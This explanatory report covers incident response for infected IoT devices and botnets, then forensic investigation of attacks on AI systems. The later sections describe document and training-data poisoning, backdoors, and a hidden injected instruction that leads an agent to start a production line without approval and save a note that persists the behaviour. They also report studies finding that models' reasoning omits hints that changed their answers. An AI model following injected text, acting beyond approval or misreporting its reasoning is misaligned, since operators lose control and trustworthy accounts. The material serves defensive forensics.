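The 2016 Mirai botnet shows why restarting an infected device is rarely enough. An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses. When another device answered on Telnet, an old service for remote logins, Mirai tried factory-set usernames and passwords from a built-in list. If one worked, Mirai sent the address and password to the attacker's server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai on the new device, which then started scanning too. A restarted device that still had its factory password could be infected again in the same way.

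Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked the botnet for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* and found that it peaked at 600,000 infections. Bursztein, a co-author, describes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* how the botnet temporarily crippled several high-profile services in September 2016. After Mirai's source code became public, other criminals adapted it to attack more services, including the web pages where owners log in to their cameras.

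Mirai normally ran only in memory, so a restart removed it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* by infecting seven devices in a laboratory, all with their factory passwords unchanged. After a restart, none showed any sign of infection, although one still had the malware's file in storage. The researchers then reconnected each device to the internet three times to see whether it would be reinfected.

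| Device | Average time to reinfection |
|---|---|
| Router | 1 min 50 s |
| Satellite TV receiver | 5 min 35 s |
| Network storage unit 1 | 14 min 35 s |
| Printer | 19 min |
| Network storage unit 3 | 37 min 47 s |
| Network storage unit 2 | 47 min 9 s |
| Camera | None within 48 hours |

The camera escaped because it refused all logins for 30 minutes after one wrong password. Mirai tried it repeatedly but never got enough guesses.

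Such short times are expected with random scanning. The older internet address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses. If, for illustration, 100,000 infected devices each tried 100 addresses a second, they would make 10 million attempts a second, and each address would receive one about every seven minutes. Taking down half the botnet would only double the wait to about 14 minutes.

The owner should therefore disconnect the device, restart it, change the password and only then reconnect it. Some devices have a built-in password that the owner cannot change, or can change only while the device is online. In those cases, the owner first has to configure the router to block incoming connections to the device.

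### Choosing how to contain an infection

A response team can order only some of the possible measures itself. In most countries, logging in to somebody else's device is an offence, even to remove malware.

| Measure | Who may order it | What it breaks | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the device | The owner, or staff with the owner's authority | Whatever the device does over the network, including alarms | As long as the device stays isolated; it may still be infected |
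| Block some of its traffic | The owner's network staff, or the internet provider within its contract and the law | Possibly updates, remote control or innocent services at the same address | Until the attacker changes servers |
| Quarantine by the internet provider | The provider, under its terms of service | Nearly all internet use in the home or office | 92% clean after 14 days in the trial by Çetin and colleagues; in an earlier group, 5 of 97 customers showed an infection again within five months |
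| Seize the control servers | A court, usually at the request of police or a company | Little for the owner | Varies; operators may have spare servers, and the devices stay vulnerable |
| Remote clean-up | A court, with police carrying it out | Possibly settings on the device, and the owner's privacy | Until reinfection, unless somebody closes the flaw |
| Replace the device | The owner | Money, working time, and evidence if staff throw the old device away | Permanently, if the new model is sound |

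It is usually best to isolate a single compromised device, then clean or replace it. When a botnet includes millions of devices in private homes, nobody can reach all the owners, so responders mostly choose between seizure, remote clean-up and quarantine, the only one of the three that has been tested in a controlled trial.

### A trial of quarantine and e-mail

Çetin and colleagues worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. They first used the signature that Mirai left in its scans to find where infected devices were. Nearly 88% of the addresses they could classify belonged to broadband providers, which can identify and contact the customers using them.

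The provider received daily infection reports from Shadowserver. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider moved 40 customers into a "walled garden", a quarantine network that allows access to only 41 domains, including webmail, online banking and sites with clean-up tools. Any other web page led to a notice about the infection. Another 40 received the clean-up instructions only by e-mail, and 43 received nothing for 14 days. The researchers counted a customer as clean only if the infection was gone by day 14 and did not reappear in the next three weeks.

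| Customers | Number | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| E-mailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Left alone | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantined earlier, with the provider's older instructions | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Customers of the provider's cheaper brand, left alone | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, left alone | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

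Only the first three groups were part of the randomised trial. Quarantine worked better than no notice, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the groups were small. The true gain could be between about 3 and 33 percentage points, based on a simple calculation from the percentages. E-mail had no measurable effect. The researchers interviewed 16 of the e-mailed customers, and only eight remembered receiving the message.

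Three-quarters of the infections among customers who heard nothing also disappeared, probably because people unplug and restart devices for other reasons. About 37% of the infections in that group were gone from the scanning data within an hour. Without this control group, the provider could have credited its e-mails with a 77% success rate. Business customers leave their devices running, which may explain why their infections lasted longer. Evidence in a home is also likely to disappear before an investigator arrives.

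Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for the low rate of reinfection. In the laboratory, most devices caught Mirai again within an hour, yet only 5 of the 97 customers from the earlier group reappeared in the infection data over five months. Some had unplugged the device for good or reset their router, which can block outside access, but customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks. The researchers could not fully rule out that other malware that their methods could not detect had taken over some of the devices.

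Quarantine also has drawbacks that the clean-up rate doesn't measure. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk. Between 10% and 19% complained that they could not work, some of them because they ran a small business on a home subscription, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider pays for the calls and may lose the customer, while most of the benefit goes to other people whom the botnet would have attacked. Providers also can quarantine only the infections they know about, and on a typical day the Shadowserver reports contained about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see.

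### What owners do with the instructions

An internet provider usually can't tell which device in a home is infected, so its instructions have to be general. Çetin and colleagues could identify the type of only 36% of the infected devices, even after scanning them. About a third of the quarantined customers reported running a virus scanner on their computer, which doesn't remove malware from a camera. These customers took longer to get rid of the infection, but about 90% had done so within two weeks, many after also unplugging a device.

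*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) studied these actions in a second randomised trial, with 177 customers of a Dutch provider. The notice listed five steps: identify the connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router, and change the router's password. The researchers then surveyed 95 of the customers. Of those who had received a notice, only 24% said they had completed all five steps, but 92% said they had completed at least one.

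In the researchers' model, completing all five steps raised the probability of a successful clean-up by 32%, while other malware in the same home lowered it by 54%. The notice had a stronger effect than the number of steps completed. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison between groups, because customers chose how many steps to follow and reported their own actions. Careful people may follow more instructions and also have better devices. Still, the results suggest that a provider should focus on making sure customers see the warning, and put the most useful step first.

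### Malware that survives a restart

Malware that writes itself into permanent storage is much harder to remove. QSnatch, which infects QNAP network storage units, changes their scheduled tasks to restart itself, redirects update requests, blocks QNAP's removal tool, and shows a fake login page that records the administrator's password. Removing QSnatch before changing the password is therefore safer, because the attacker may otherwise get the new password too.

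*Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) compared 228 customers who had QSnatch with 107 who had Mirai and 425 who had Windows malware. On average, QSnatch infections lasted five times as long as Mirai infections and three times as long as Windows infections. After 180 days, 30% of the QSnatch customers were still infected, while nearly all the Mirai and Windows infections were gone.

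QNAP's instructions contained 84 actions. The internet provider reduced them to nine. The owner downloads new firmware and the removal tool on a computer, installs both by hand and runs a scan. Most of the 57 owners the researchers interviewed did not find this difficult, but most described themselves as technically skilled and many worked in IT, unlike most camera owners.

Late warnings caused part of the delay. The provider was changing its computer system, so some customers received their notice only after the second or third report of an infection. The researchers found that owners generally cleaned up soon after a notice arrived. A late notice matters more for QSnatch, which stays until the owner acts, than for Mirai, which a power cut can remove, or for Windows malware, which a virus scanner may remove unprompted.

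### Seizing the servers: Aisuru and Kimwolf

Police can act against a botnet without touching the infected devices. A court orders the companies that register domains or rent out servers to hand over those the botnet uses, and the devices then receive no more commands. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany did this on 19 March 2026 to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the four had compromised more than three million devices. According to CyberInsider, they had carried out hundreds of thousands of attacks, some reaching 30 terabits per second.

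All four botnets descended from Mirai, according to *U.S., Canada and Germany Disrupt Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad Botnets*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Most of the infected devices were routers, cameras and video recorders. The usual advice to hide devices behind a router doesn't protect them from Kimwolf, because it spreads through residential proxy services and attacks from a device already inside the network.

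Kimwolf kept running after the seizure. Bada (2026), in *Boîtiers Android TV*, reports that a seventh version had been active since February, a month before the seizure, and continued after an arrest in May. This version keeps its directory of control servers on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where no court can make a registrar delete it. Police can still seize each server, but the operator can publish a new address. An organisation has a better defence than the police, because TV boxes and cameras don't need to read a blockchain and it can block them from doing so on its network.

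Arrests may do more to discourage future operators. Krebs on Security reports that one suspect, whom it named in February, faces hacking charges in Canada and the United States. So far, there is little sign that victims everywhere are better off. In June, *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026), an article in the Russian outlet CNews, reported that denial-of-service attacks in Russia had not eased. This does not prove that Aisuru survived, because attackers can rent other botnets.

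Some botnets have no central server to seize. In Sality, which dates from at least 2003 and is made up of ordinary computers, the infected machines passed orders to one another. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, describes how the security company CrowdStrike and its partners used this network to cut off more than 15,000 computers from the botnet. CrowdStrike called it the most complex botnet takeover it had carried out. The malware remained on the computers, and CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes finding and cleaning them as the longer task.

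### Remote clean-up under a court order

A court can also allow police to send commands to the infected devices themselves. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the KV botnet's malware from hundreds of American routers. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. The FBI also blocked the routers from communicating with the botnet. It had tested its commands on the same models beforehand.

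This removed the malware without waiting for owners to act, which helped because many ignore e-mails. But the protection was temporary, because restarting the router removed the FBI's block and left the router open to reinfection. A permanent change would have survived a restart, but a mistake in it could have disabled equipment whose owners did not know the police were working on it.

Remote clean-up is most useful when the malware is dangerous, the devices are few and similar, and police can test on every model. It is poorly suited to a botnet of many different TV boxes. A court also has authority only within its own country, while most botnets span many. No controlled study has compared remote clean-up with quarantine, so nobody knows how many devices stay clean.

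### Devices infected before sale

A factory reset restores the software a device's maker installed, so it doesn't remove malware that the maker included. BADBOX 2.0 is the best-known botnet to include devices with preinstalled malware. The FBI warned the public about it in June 2025, and Google sued its operators in July, putting the number of infected devices at more than 10 million. Neither the warning nor the lawsuit removed the malware from devices already in people's homes. BADBOX 3.0 existed by November 2026, according to *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026).

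Google took stronger action against XCPE, the botnet of TV boxes that Videostrong had built. It ended its business with the manufacturer and took legal action to remove the domains and servers that controlled the boxes. Google found that Videostrong also sold other criminals access to the boxes and loaded their programs onto them. With the servers gone, Videostrong can't easily load more, but the programs already on a box may still have servers of their own.

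Even a software update from the maker may be unsafe. GreedyRat is a botnet of TV boxes with more than 100,000 active devices a day, according to The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash via Legitimate Bandwidth-Sharing* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) reports that at least one of its infection routes was a box maker's firmware update. About 83% of the infected devices had hardware addresses from four ranges, so a team can search its network for those. Any match needs further checking, because hardware addresses do not identify devices reliably.

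Some other products do not work without the unwanted software. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) describes the Superbox, a streaming box sold for about $400 at large American retailers. Experts warned that it required software that relays strangers' internet traffic. Removing that software would leave the owner without the service they had paid for, so a response team has no clean, working state to restore.

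If the maker installed the malware, a firmware hash that matches the maker's does not show that the device is clean. If possible, the team should obtain an unopened device of the same model and record its traffic from the first time it is switched on, to capture any further programs the malware downloads. If the new device contacts the same servers as the suspect ones, the team can stop looking for an intruder in its own network and take the problem to its supplier.

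The team should replace the boxes, keep one as evidence, and change the Wi-Fi password stored on them. It should also check nearby devices for other infections. Poireault (2026) notes in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* that the NetNut network and its Popa botnet had infected devices with variants of Mirai.

### Devices without further updates

A device that its maker no longer supports may be clean after a restart and still have the flaw that let the attacker in. Replacing it is the only complete solution. An organisation that can't do so yet can put the device on a separate network, block incoming connections, and allow only the outgoing ones that the device needs. This gives attackers fewer ways to reach the device, but one who controls a permitted server still can.

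The owner should set a date for replacement at the same time, because temporary arrangements tend to become permanent. A camera is easy to replace, but an infusion pump may need new approvals and staff training, and an industrial controller may be part of a production line built around it.

Empl's doctoral dissertation, *Incident Response for the Internet of Things* (2025), explains why industrial equipment often goes unpatched. Manufacturers build it to run for decades, so some plants still depend on software as old as Windows 3.11, and many controllers exchange messages without encryption. Operators can rarely stop production to install an update, so when a new flaw appears, they need a workaround, such as closing a service or restricting who can connect to it.

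### Equipment that controls a physical process

Disconnecting a compromised device before investigating it is the usual rule, but this can be dangerous when the device controls a physical process. The team should disconnect such a device only when someone who understands the process has confirmed what will happen, or when the attacker is already causing greater danger than disconnection would. The decision depends on how quickly the attack or the disconnection could cause harm.

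Suppose the controller of a pharmacy's cold store contacts an unfamiliar address every minute. The store is at 4 °C, the medicines are safe up to 8 °C, and the store warms by 1 °C every 20 minutes without cooling. If disconnecting the controller stops the cooling, the pharmacist has 80 minutes to move the medicines to another refrigerator. The move takes 45 minutes, so she could finish in time even if the cooling failed suddenly.

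It would be better to move the medicines before disconnecting the controller. Until they have been moved, the team blocks only the unfamiliar address, leaves the connection to the manufacturer's cloud in place, and puts a separate thermometer with its own alarm in the room. If the attacker starts changing the temperature, the team disconnects the controller at once and the staff run the cooling by hand, if they can. If moving the medicines took two hours, the team would need a second refrigerator nearby or a manual thermostat before it could safely disconnect the controller.

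Collecting evidence also needs more care. Recording network traffic is normally safe, but an active scan can crash an old controller, and logging in may slow it down at a critical moment. The team may have to wait until the next planned stop to collect the memory and firmware, and lose some evidence in the meantime.

### Tests of digital twins and device playbooks

Responders can use a digital twin, a software copy of a system, to test a step before taking it on the real one. Empl reviewed 201 papers on digital twins in security and found that most concerned detection. Few dealt with response or recovery, where safe practice would help most.

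Empl's own prototypes run on small test networks. One uses digital twins to manage sensors that have no internet address and communicate through a hub. An ordinary network scan misses these sensors, so the software has to log in to the hub to find them. The software compares the network with a desired state and recommends changes, and an analyst decides whether to make them. If responders isolate the hub, they also disconnect every sensor behind it.

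A prototype called SOAR4IoT carries out playbooks automatically. Empl tested it with Xiaomi temperature sensors and IKEA light bulbs connected to a Raspberry Pi. When a security tool reports a threat, the software looks for a matching device and playbook. One playbook updates the firmware of devices that Mirai could infect. Another removes suspicious devices in a Sybil attack, in which an attacker invents false identities on the network. Both playbooks ran successfully, which shows that the software can control devices of different makes. But the tests did not include devices whose failure could harm people, and the Mirai playbook needs an update that many manufacturers never provide.

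Another experiment concerned the workarounds that operators use in place of patches. Empl and colleagues wrote a program that turns security advisories, notices in which manufacturers and agencies describe a flaw, into playbooks in the CACAO format. It produced 71 playbooks from 79 advisories, and the researchers then checked every action by hand.

| Source of the advisories | Correct actions found | Correct actions missed | Wrong actions proposed |
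|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 154 | 42 | 2 |
| Cisco | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CISA | 70 | 94 | 249 |

The Siemens results are good enough to save an engineer time, as long as she looks for the roughly one-fifth of actions that the program missed. The 99.6% accuracy for Cisco means very little, since there were only two actions to find. Almost four in five of the actions proposed from CISA's advisories, which came as ordinary web pages rather than in a structured format, were wrong. Running those actions automatically on a production line would be reckless. Manufacturers could remove much of the problem by publishing advisories in a standard format, which costs them far less than supporting old equipment.

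Ready-made playbooks need changes too. In a separate study of 1,217 playbooks from 14 sources, Empl and colleagues found a median of ten steps per playbook, and 91% combined more than one kind of step, such as investigating and blocking. Of 147 people they surveyed, 79% said their organisation's technology influenced how they wrote playbooks. The researchers' example is a playbook that sends messages through Microsoft Teams in a company that uses Slack. For the cold store, a ready-made playbook would lack the 80 minutes, the location of the second refrigerator and the name of the pharmacist who may order the disconnection.

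## Investigating an attack on an AI system

Investigators can often tell that a camera is infected by comparing its firmware with the manufacturer's copy. A similar comparison rarely explains a chatbot's false answer, because the answer depends on the prompt, the documents, the model version and chance. Investigators therefore save the system as it was, list the possible causes, and test each one on an isolated copy.

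### Saving the evidence

As with a connected device, the team first copies whatever will disappear soonest. This is usually the context, which is all the text the model had as input when it produced an answer. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated context may exist only briefly, before or during a run. The team then copies the memory, the retrieval store, the standing instructions, the tool permissions and the logs. If it runs the model itself, it also copies the model file. Otherwise it notes the model version and asks the provider to preserve its records.

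A retrieval store often has a separate search index, and the team needs both. If an attacker altered an entry and later restored the original, the index may still contain the altered version.

CoSAI recommends making these copies before containing the attack. Some of the containment measures it suggests, such as resetting an assistant's memory and purging its conversations, would otherwise destroy evidence. If an agent is still sending out customer data, the team should revoke its access to tools first and make the copies afterwards.

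The team should take particular care to preserve the original output because a replay may not reproduce it. They should save the raw text as well as a screenshot, since a screenshot would not show hidden characters or the full address behind a link. They should also record the settings that control the model's randomness, hash each copy, and note who has handled it. If the operator trains later models on users' conversations, the team also has to remove the attacker's messages from the training queue.

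### From a timeline to competing explanations

Investigators use session identifiers to put records from different systems on one timeline, and they have to correct for differences between clocks, which can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the call centre assistant promised a free return at 09:01, and the document store recorded a suspicious edit at 09:03. If the store's clock was four minutes fast, the edit happened at 08:59 and could have caused the promise.

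The team then lists every plausible explanation before testing any, because investigators can easily stop at the first suspicious edit. For the free returns, the list might look like this.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted an entry in the store | Restore the entry's earlier version | The promise stops |
| The assistant's memory is contaminated | Start with an empty memory | The promise stops for the affected users |
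| Someone changed the standing instructions | Restore the earlier instructions | The promise stops for everyone |
| The provider changed the model | Use the earlier version, if it is still available | The promise stops with the same documents |
| The answer was a chance error | Repeat the prompt without changing anything | The promise appears rarely, whichever part the team replaces |
| The customer's transcript is false | Look for the conversation in the company's log | The log has no such answer |

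Changing one part at a time can still mislead investigators if two parts work together. A planted entry might work only on the newest model, so the promise would stop appearing if the team restored either the old entry or the old model. A team that restored only the old model would blame the provider and leave the planted entry in place. Testing all four combinations of old and new entry and model would show that the promise appears only when the planted entry and the newest model are used together.

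The copy of the agent must not be able to send real messages or issue real refunds, so investigators replace its tools with imitations that return the responses recorded during the incident. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If it makes a different call during a replay, there may be no recorded response, and the investigator has to invent one or end the run.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

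A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software then normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "free" has a 10% probability where the assistant states the price of a return, about one customer in ten will read that returns are free. Each token drawn affects all the later ones, so two answers can begin identically and end quite differently.

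A setting called temperature controls how much the software favours the most likely tokens. Answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens.

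The differences came from rounding. A server processes requests from several users in batches, and batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can change the last digits of the total. That is enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculation so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were the same. A team that runs its own model can do this, although it slows the model somewhat, but customers of a hosted model usually have to accept the variation.

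Replaying an attack so that the system gives exactly the same answer each time helps investigators study that answer closely. It does not show how often the attack works, because repeating the same random draw 100 times gives only one observation.

### What a replay can prove

If an attack succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that n independent replays all fail is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the team needs 29 replays, since n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4. Attacks that succeed less often require many more replays.

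| Success rate of the attack | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even if all 29 replays fail, the attack may still work. The team can only say, with 95% confidence, that the attack succeeds less than about 10% of the time under those conditions.

The calculation assumes that the replays are independent. They are not independent if the provider returns a stored answer to a repeated question, or if the assistant remembers the previous replay. The team should restore the saved state before every run and check that the software is not reusing random numbers.

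Seeing the false answer once shows that the system can produce it, but not that the suspect entry caused it. To show that, the team has to compare more than 29 runs with the entry to as many without it. If the assistant promised free returns in 3 of 29 runs with the entry and in none of 29 without it, all three would fall in the first group by chance about 12% of the time. If it did so in 12 of 100 runs with the entry and in none of 100 without it, that probability would be below one in a thousand.

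A clear difference between the groups does not prove what caused the false promise in one customer's conversation. Suppose the promise appears in 12% of runs with the entry and 1% without it. Then about 11 in 12 of the false promises made with the entry present would not have occurred without it. If the log also records that the assistant retrieved the entry before answering this customer, the entry is very probably the cause. A company can reasonably act on that, although a court may require more evidence.

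A silent update to the provider's model can invalidate the test. Suppose the provider replaces the model after 14 of the 29 replays, and the new one resists the attack completely. The team then had only a 77% chance of seeing the attack, but believes it had a 95% chance. If the update came before the test and cut the attack's success rate to 1%, the team would have only a 25% chance of seeing it in 29 replays.

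The team should save the version identifier with every answer and ask the model the same set of ordinary questions at the start and end of the test. If the answers differ markedly, something in the system has probably changed, although a small update may not show up. Alternating runs with and without the suspect entry also helps, because an update then affects both groups about equally. Alternating runs cannot restore the old model, however, so the team may end up with a good test of a system that no longer resembles the one the attacker used.

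### Tracing a mistake to poisoned training data

Replays can point to the model as the faulty part, but they do not show which training examples made it faulty. An early tool for finding them came from Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*. It starts from one known mistake, for example a face-recognition model that admitted a stranger wearing a particular pair of glasses, and works in four steps:

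1. It groups the training examples by how each one affects the model's parameters.
2. It makes a copy of the model "unlearn" one group, which approximates a model trained without that group and avoids training again from the beginning.
3. It checks whether the mistake has become weaker. If it has not, the group is innocent and the tool sets it aside.
4. It divides the remaining examples again and repeats the process until it can set no more aside.

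Shan and colleagues tested the tool on image recognition and malware classification. They used three attacks with wrongly labelled examples and three in which the labels looked correct. Across all six, the tool found 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and more than 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned. At those rates, a team facing 1,000 poisoned examples would find 968 of them, discard about 16 clean ones, and leave 32 in place. Those 32 might be enough to keep a weak backdoor working, so the team would have to retrain the model and test it again.

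The tool also needs the complete training data, and it only works if poisoning caused the mistake. If the glasses were an evasion attack on a sound model, there would be no poisoned examples to find. Companies that rent a language model almost never have its training data, and those models are far larger than the classifiers in these tests. The method is more realistic for a company that trains its own classifier or adapts a model with a few thousand examples of its own.

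### Tracing a mistake to poisoned documents

Researchers later applied tracing to retrieval stores, which are easier to investigate because the operator has all the documents. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) presented the first such system, RAGForensics, in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A user reports a question and the wrong answer to it. The system retrieves the documents that best match the question, and a language model assesses whether each one could have led to that answer. The system removes the documents the model flags, retrieves the next-best matches, and repeats the process until the model flags none of the retrieved documents.

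Repeating the retrieval matters because an attacker may have planted ten versions of the same lie. If the team deleted only the five that the assistant had read, the assistant would retrieve the other five instead.

Zhang and colleagues found the system effective on several datasets against the leading poisoning attacks of the time. They had one advantage in their test, because they had planted the false texts and knew the right answers. In a company's data store, an entry offering free returns until Sunday could be an attack, a real holiday offer or an employee's mistake. The judge can link the entry to the wrong answer, but investigators can find out which of these it was only from the change log and the person responsible for the policy.

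*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes RAGOrigin, a successor from many of the same researchers that relies less on one judgement. It scores each candidate text on how highly the search ranked it, how relevant it is to the question, and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It then separates the scores into two clusters, so nobody has to choose a threshold. It does not need access to the model's internal calculations. The researchers tested it on seven datasets and 15 attacks, including some designed to evade it and some involving several attackers at once, and it did better than the earlier methods they compared it with.

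A response team without these tools can run a simpler test. If the assistant read five entries, the team can test all five together, then remove each in turn, then try each alone. Replaying each of these 11 combinations 100 times takes 1,100 runs, which cost $22 at two cents a run. The team needs to try each entry alone because removing one may change nothing if another contains the same false claim.

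### Recovering a model from a computer's memory

Some models continue to learn after installation, so the version on a device may differ from every copy the manufacturer has. If an attacker feeds such a model bad examples in the field, only the version running on the device will contain the result. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) presents a way to recover that version.

The investigator first copies the computer's main memory and the memory of its graphics processor, where models usually run. These copies contain the model's parameters in scattered pieces. Forensic software finds objects created by the Python program that ran the model and follows their links to the lower-level structures that contain the parameters. It then rebuilds the model and runs it on a laboratory machine, where the investigator can test it for backdoors.

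Oygenblik and colleagues recovered the parameters of 30 models with 100% accuracy. The models ran on three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most common frameworks at the time, and used standard datasets of small images, American road signs and film reviews. Whether investigators then find a backdoor depends on the tests they apply.

Investigators have to copy the memory before anyone restarts the machine, and the software has to recognise the framework's internal structures, which can change between versions. These experiments did not include language models spread over several processors, which many companies have since adopted. Customers of a hosted model cannot copy the provider's memory. If a model's parameters never change after installation, comparing the hash of its file takes much less work. The method is therefore most useful for a device such as a road-sign camera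 that adapts to its surroundings.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

An agent's harmful action may be the last of a hundred steps, so investigators reconstruct the whole sequence of reads, decisions, tool calls and memory writes. The table shows how such a sequence might look for the AI Safety Institute's production-planning agent, which read a hidden instruction in an outside report and started a warehouse line at night. The times and details are invented.

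| Time | Recorded step | What the investigator checks |
|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | The agent reads the outside report | The exact text, including anything a person would not see |
| 01:11 | Its reasoning text mentions an urgent order for 400 units | Where the number 400 first appeared |
| 01:12 | It saves a note to fill urgent orders without asking | Which later sessions read the note |
| 01:14 | It calls the tool that starts line 2 | Which account it used, and whether anyone approved the call |
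| 01:15 | The line controller confirms the start | Whether the controller's own log agrees |

The investigator starts with the harmful call and works backwards. If the number 400 appears in the hidden sentence and nowhere earlier, that sentence probably caused the call. Names, addresses and account numbers are also useful for tracing because an agent often copies them unchanged. To test the link, the team restores the agent to its state at 01:09 and runs it repeatedly with and without the hidden sentence.

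The team must also find any later sessions affected by the note saved at 01:12, and check any further notes saved in them. Even if someone deletes the report, the note can cause the same behaviour a week later in a session that contains no injected text.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the identity behind every tool call, because an agent may act with a user's permissions or its own. They also distinguish between how independently an agent was designed to act and how independently it acted during the incident. If a supervisor is required to approve each start of the line but approved this one automatically from her phone, the investigation has to cover the approval process too.

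Records of low-level actions can be hard to interpret. For example, an agent that operates a web browser may record only the screen position of each click. Without a copy of the page, investigators can't tell whether it pressed "approve" or "cancel". When several agents work together, their combined actions may have caused the harm even though each behaved as intended, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. A compromised agent may also have changed its own log, so investigators compare that log with the records of the databases and web servers the agent used.

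If investigators ask the agent why it started the line, it will usually give a fluent reason. It produces that reason by writing new text about the transcript, without reliable access to the calculation that led to the call, so the reason may be wrong. The injected sentence may also shape the explanation if it is still in the context.

The reasoning text saved at the time is better evidence, although it is often incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with hints to the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so those percentages may not apply today, but investigators still should not treat the absence of a document from the reasoning as proof that it had no influence. The reasoning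 can still provide leads. For example, if the agent mentions an urgent order, the team can search for the document that contained it.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly with the help of one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report the company published on 3 November.

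The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets installed a tampered developer tool. The company noticed the malware, gave him a new computer and changed his login details, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and with whom. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews for a fake company, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs payments. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets, before moving on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

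Two different AI tools were involved in this incident. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, emphasises the first engineer, who wanted to install an AI coding tool. While searching for it, he clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. The coding tool was therefore only the reason for his search. The attackers used the other tool, an internal one, in October.

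The published findings show that this tool belonged to Binance, that the attackers already controlled an employee's computer when they used it, and that it helped them reach two more developers. They used the tool nine days before the theft, and Constantin's account of the theft mentions only stolen credentials and a script. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues that the other steps needed no AI model: a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal has a commercial interest, since his company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his list agrees with Binance's account. It also fits earlier studies cited by Pustozerova and colleagues, in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing and stolen passwords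 to sophisticated attacks on models.

The tool's role is much less clear. Constantin and Segal each describe it in a single general sentence that could fit at least four different events.

| What the attackers may have done | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Asked the tool for information about the developers' systems | The questions sent from the engineer's account, and the answers |
| Had the tool run commands that the engineer could not run himself | The tool calls, and the permissions of the account behind them |
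| Planted instructions that the tool followed when the developers used it | The text the tool read in the developers' sessions |
| Used the tool's update or sharing function to deliver malware | Hashes of the files it delivered |

Only the third of these would be a prompt injection. In the other three, the model might have worked as its designers intended, and Binance would need to correct the tool's access or distribution. The attackers also might not have needed the tool, because they might have reached the same two developers a little later with an ordinary script. To find out, investigators would have to test what the engineer's account could do without the tool.

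Later statements provide only indirect evidence. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that co-chief executive Yi He said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions while adopting AI. This makes excessive access a more likely explanation, but employees' permissions and the tool's permissions may have differed. Binance has invited three outside security companies to carry out audits, which could settle the question if it publishes the results. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, reports that the company has withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials and rebuilt systems. Rebuilding would have erased the evidence on those systems unless someone had copied it first.

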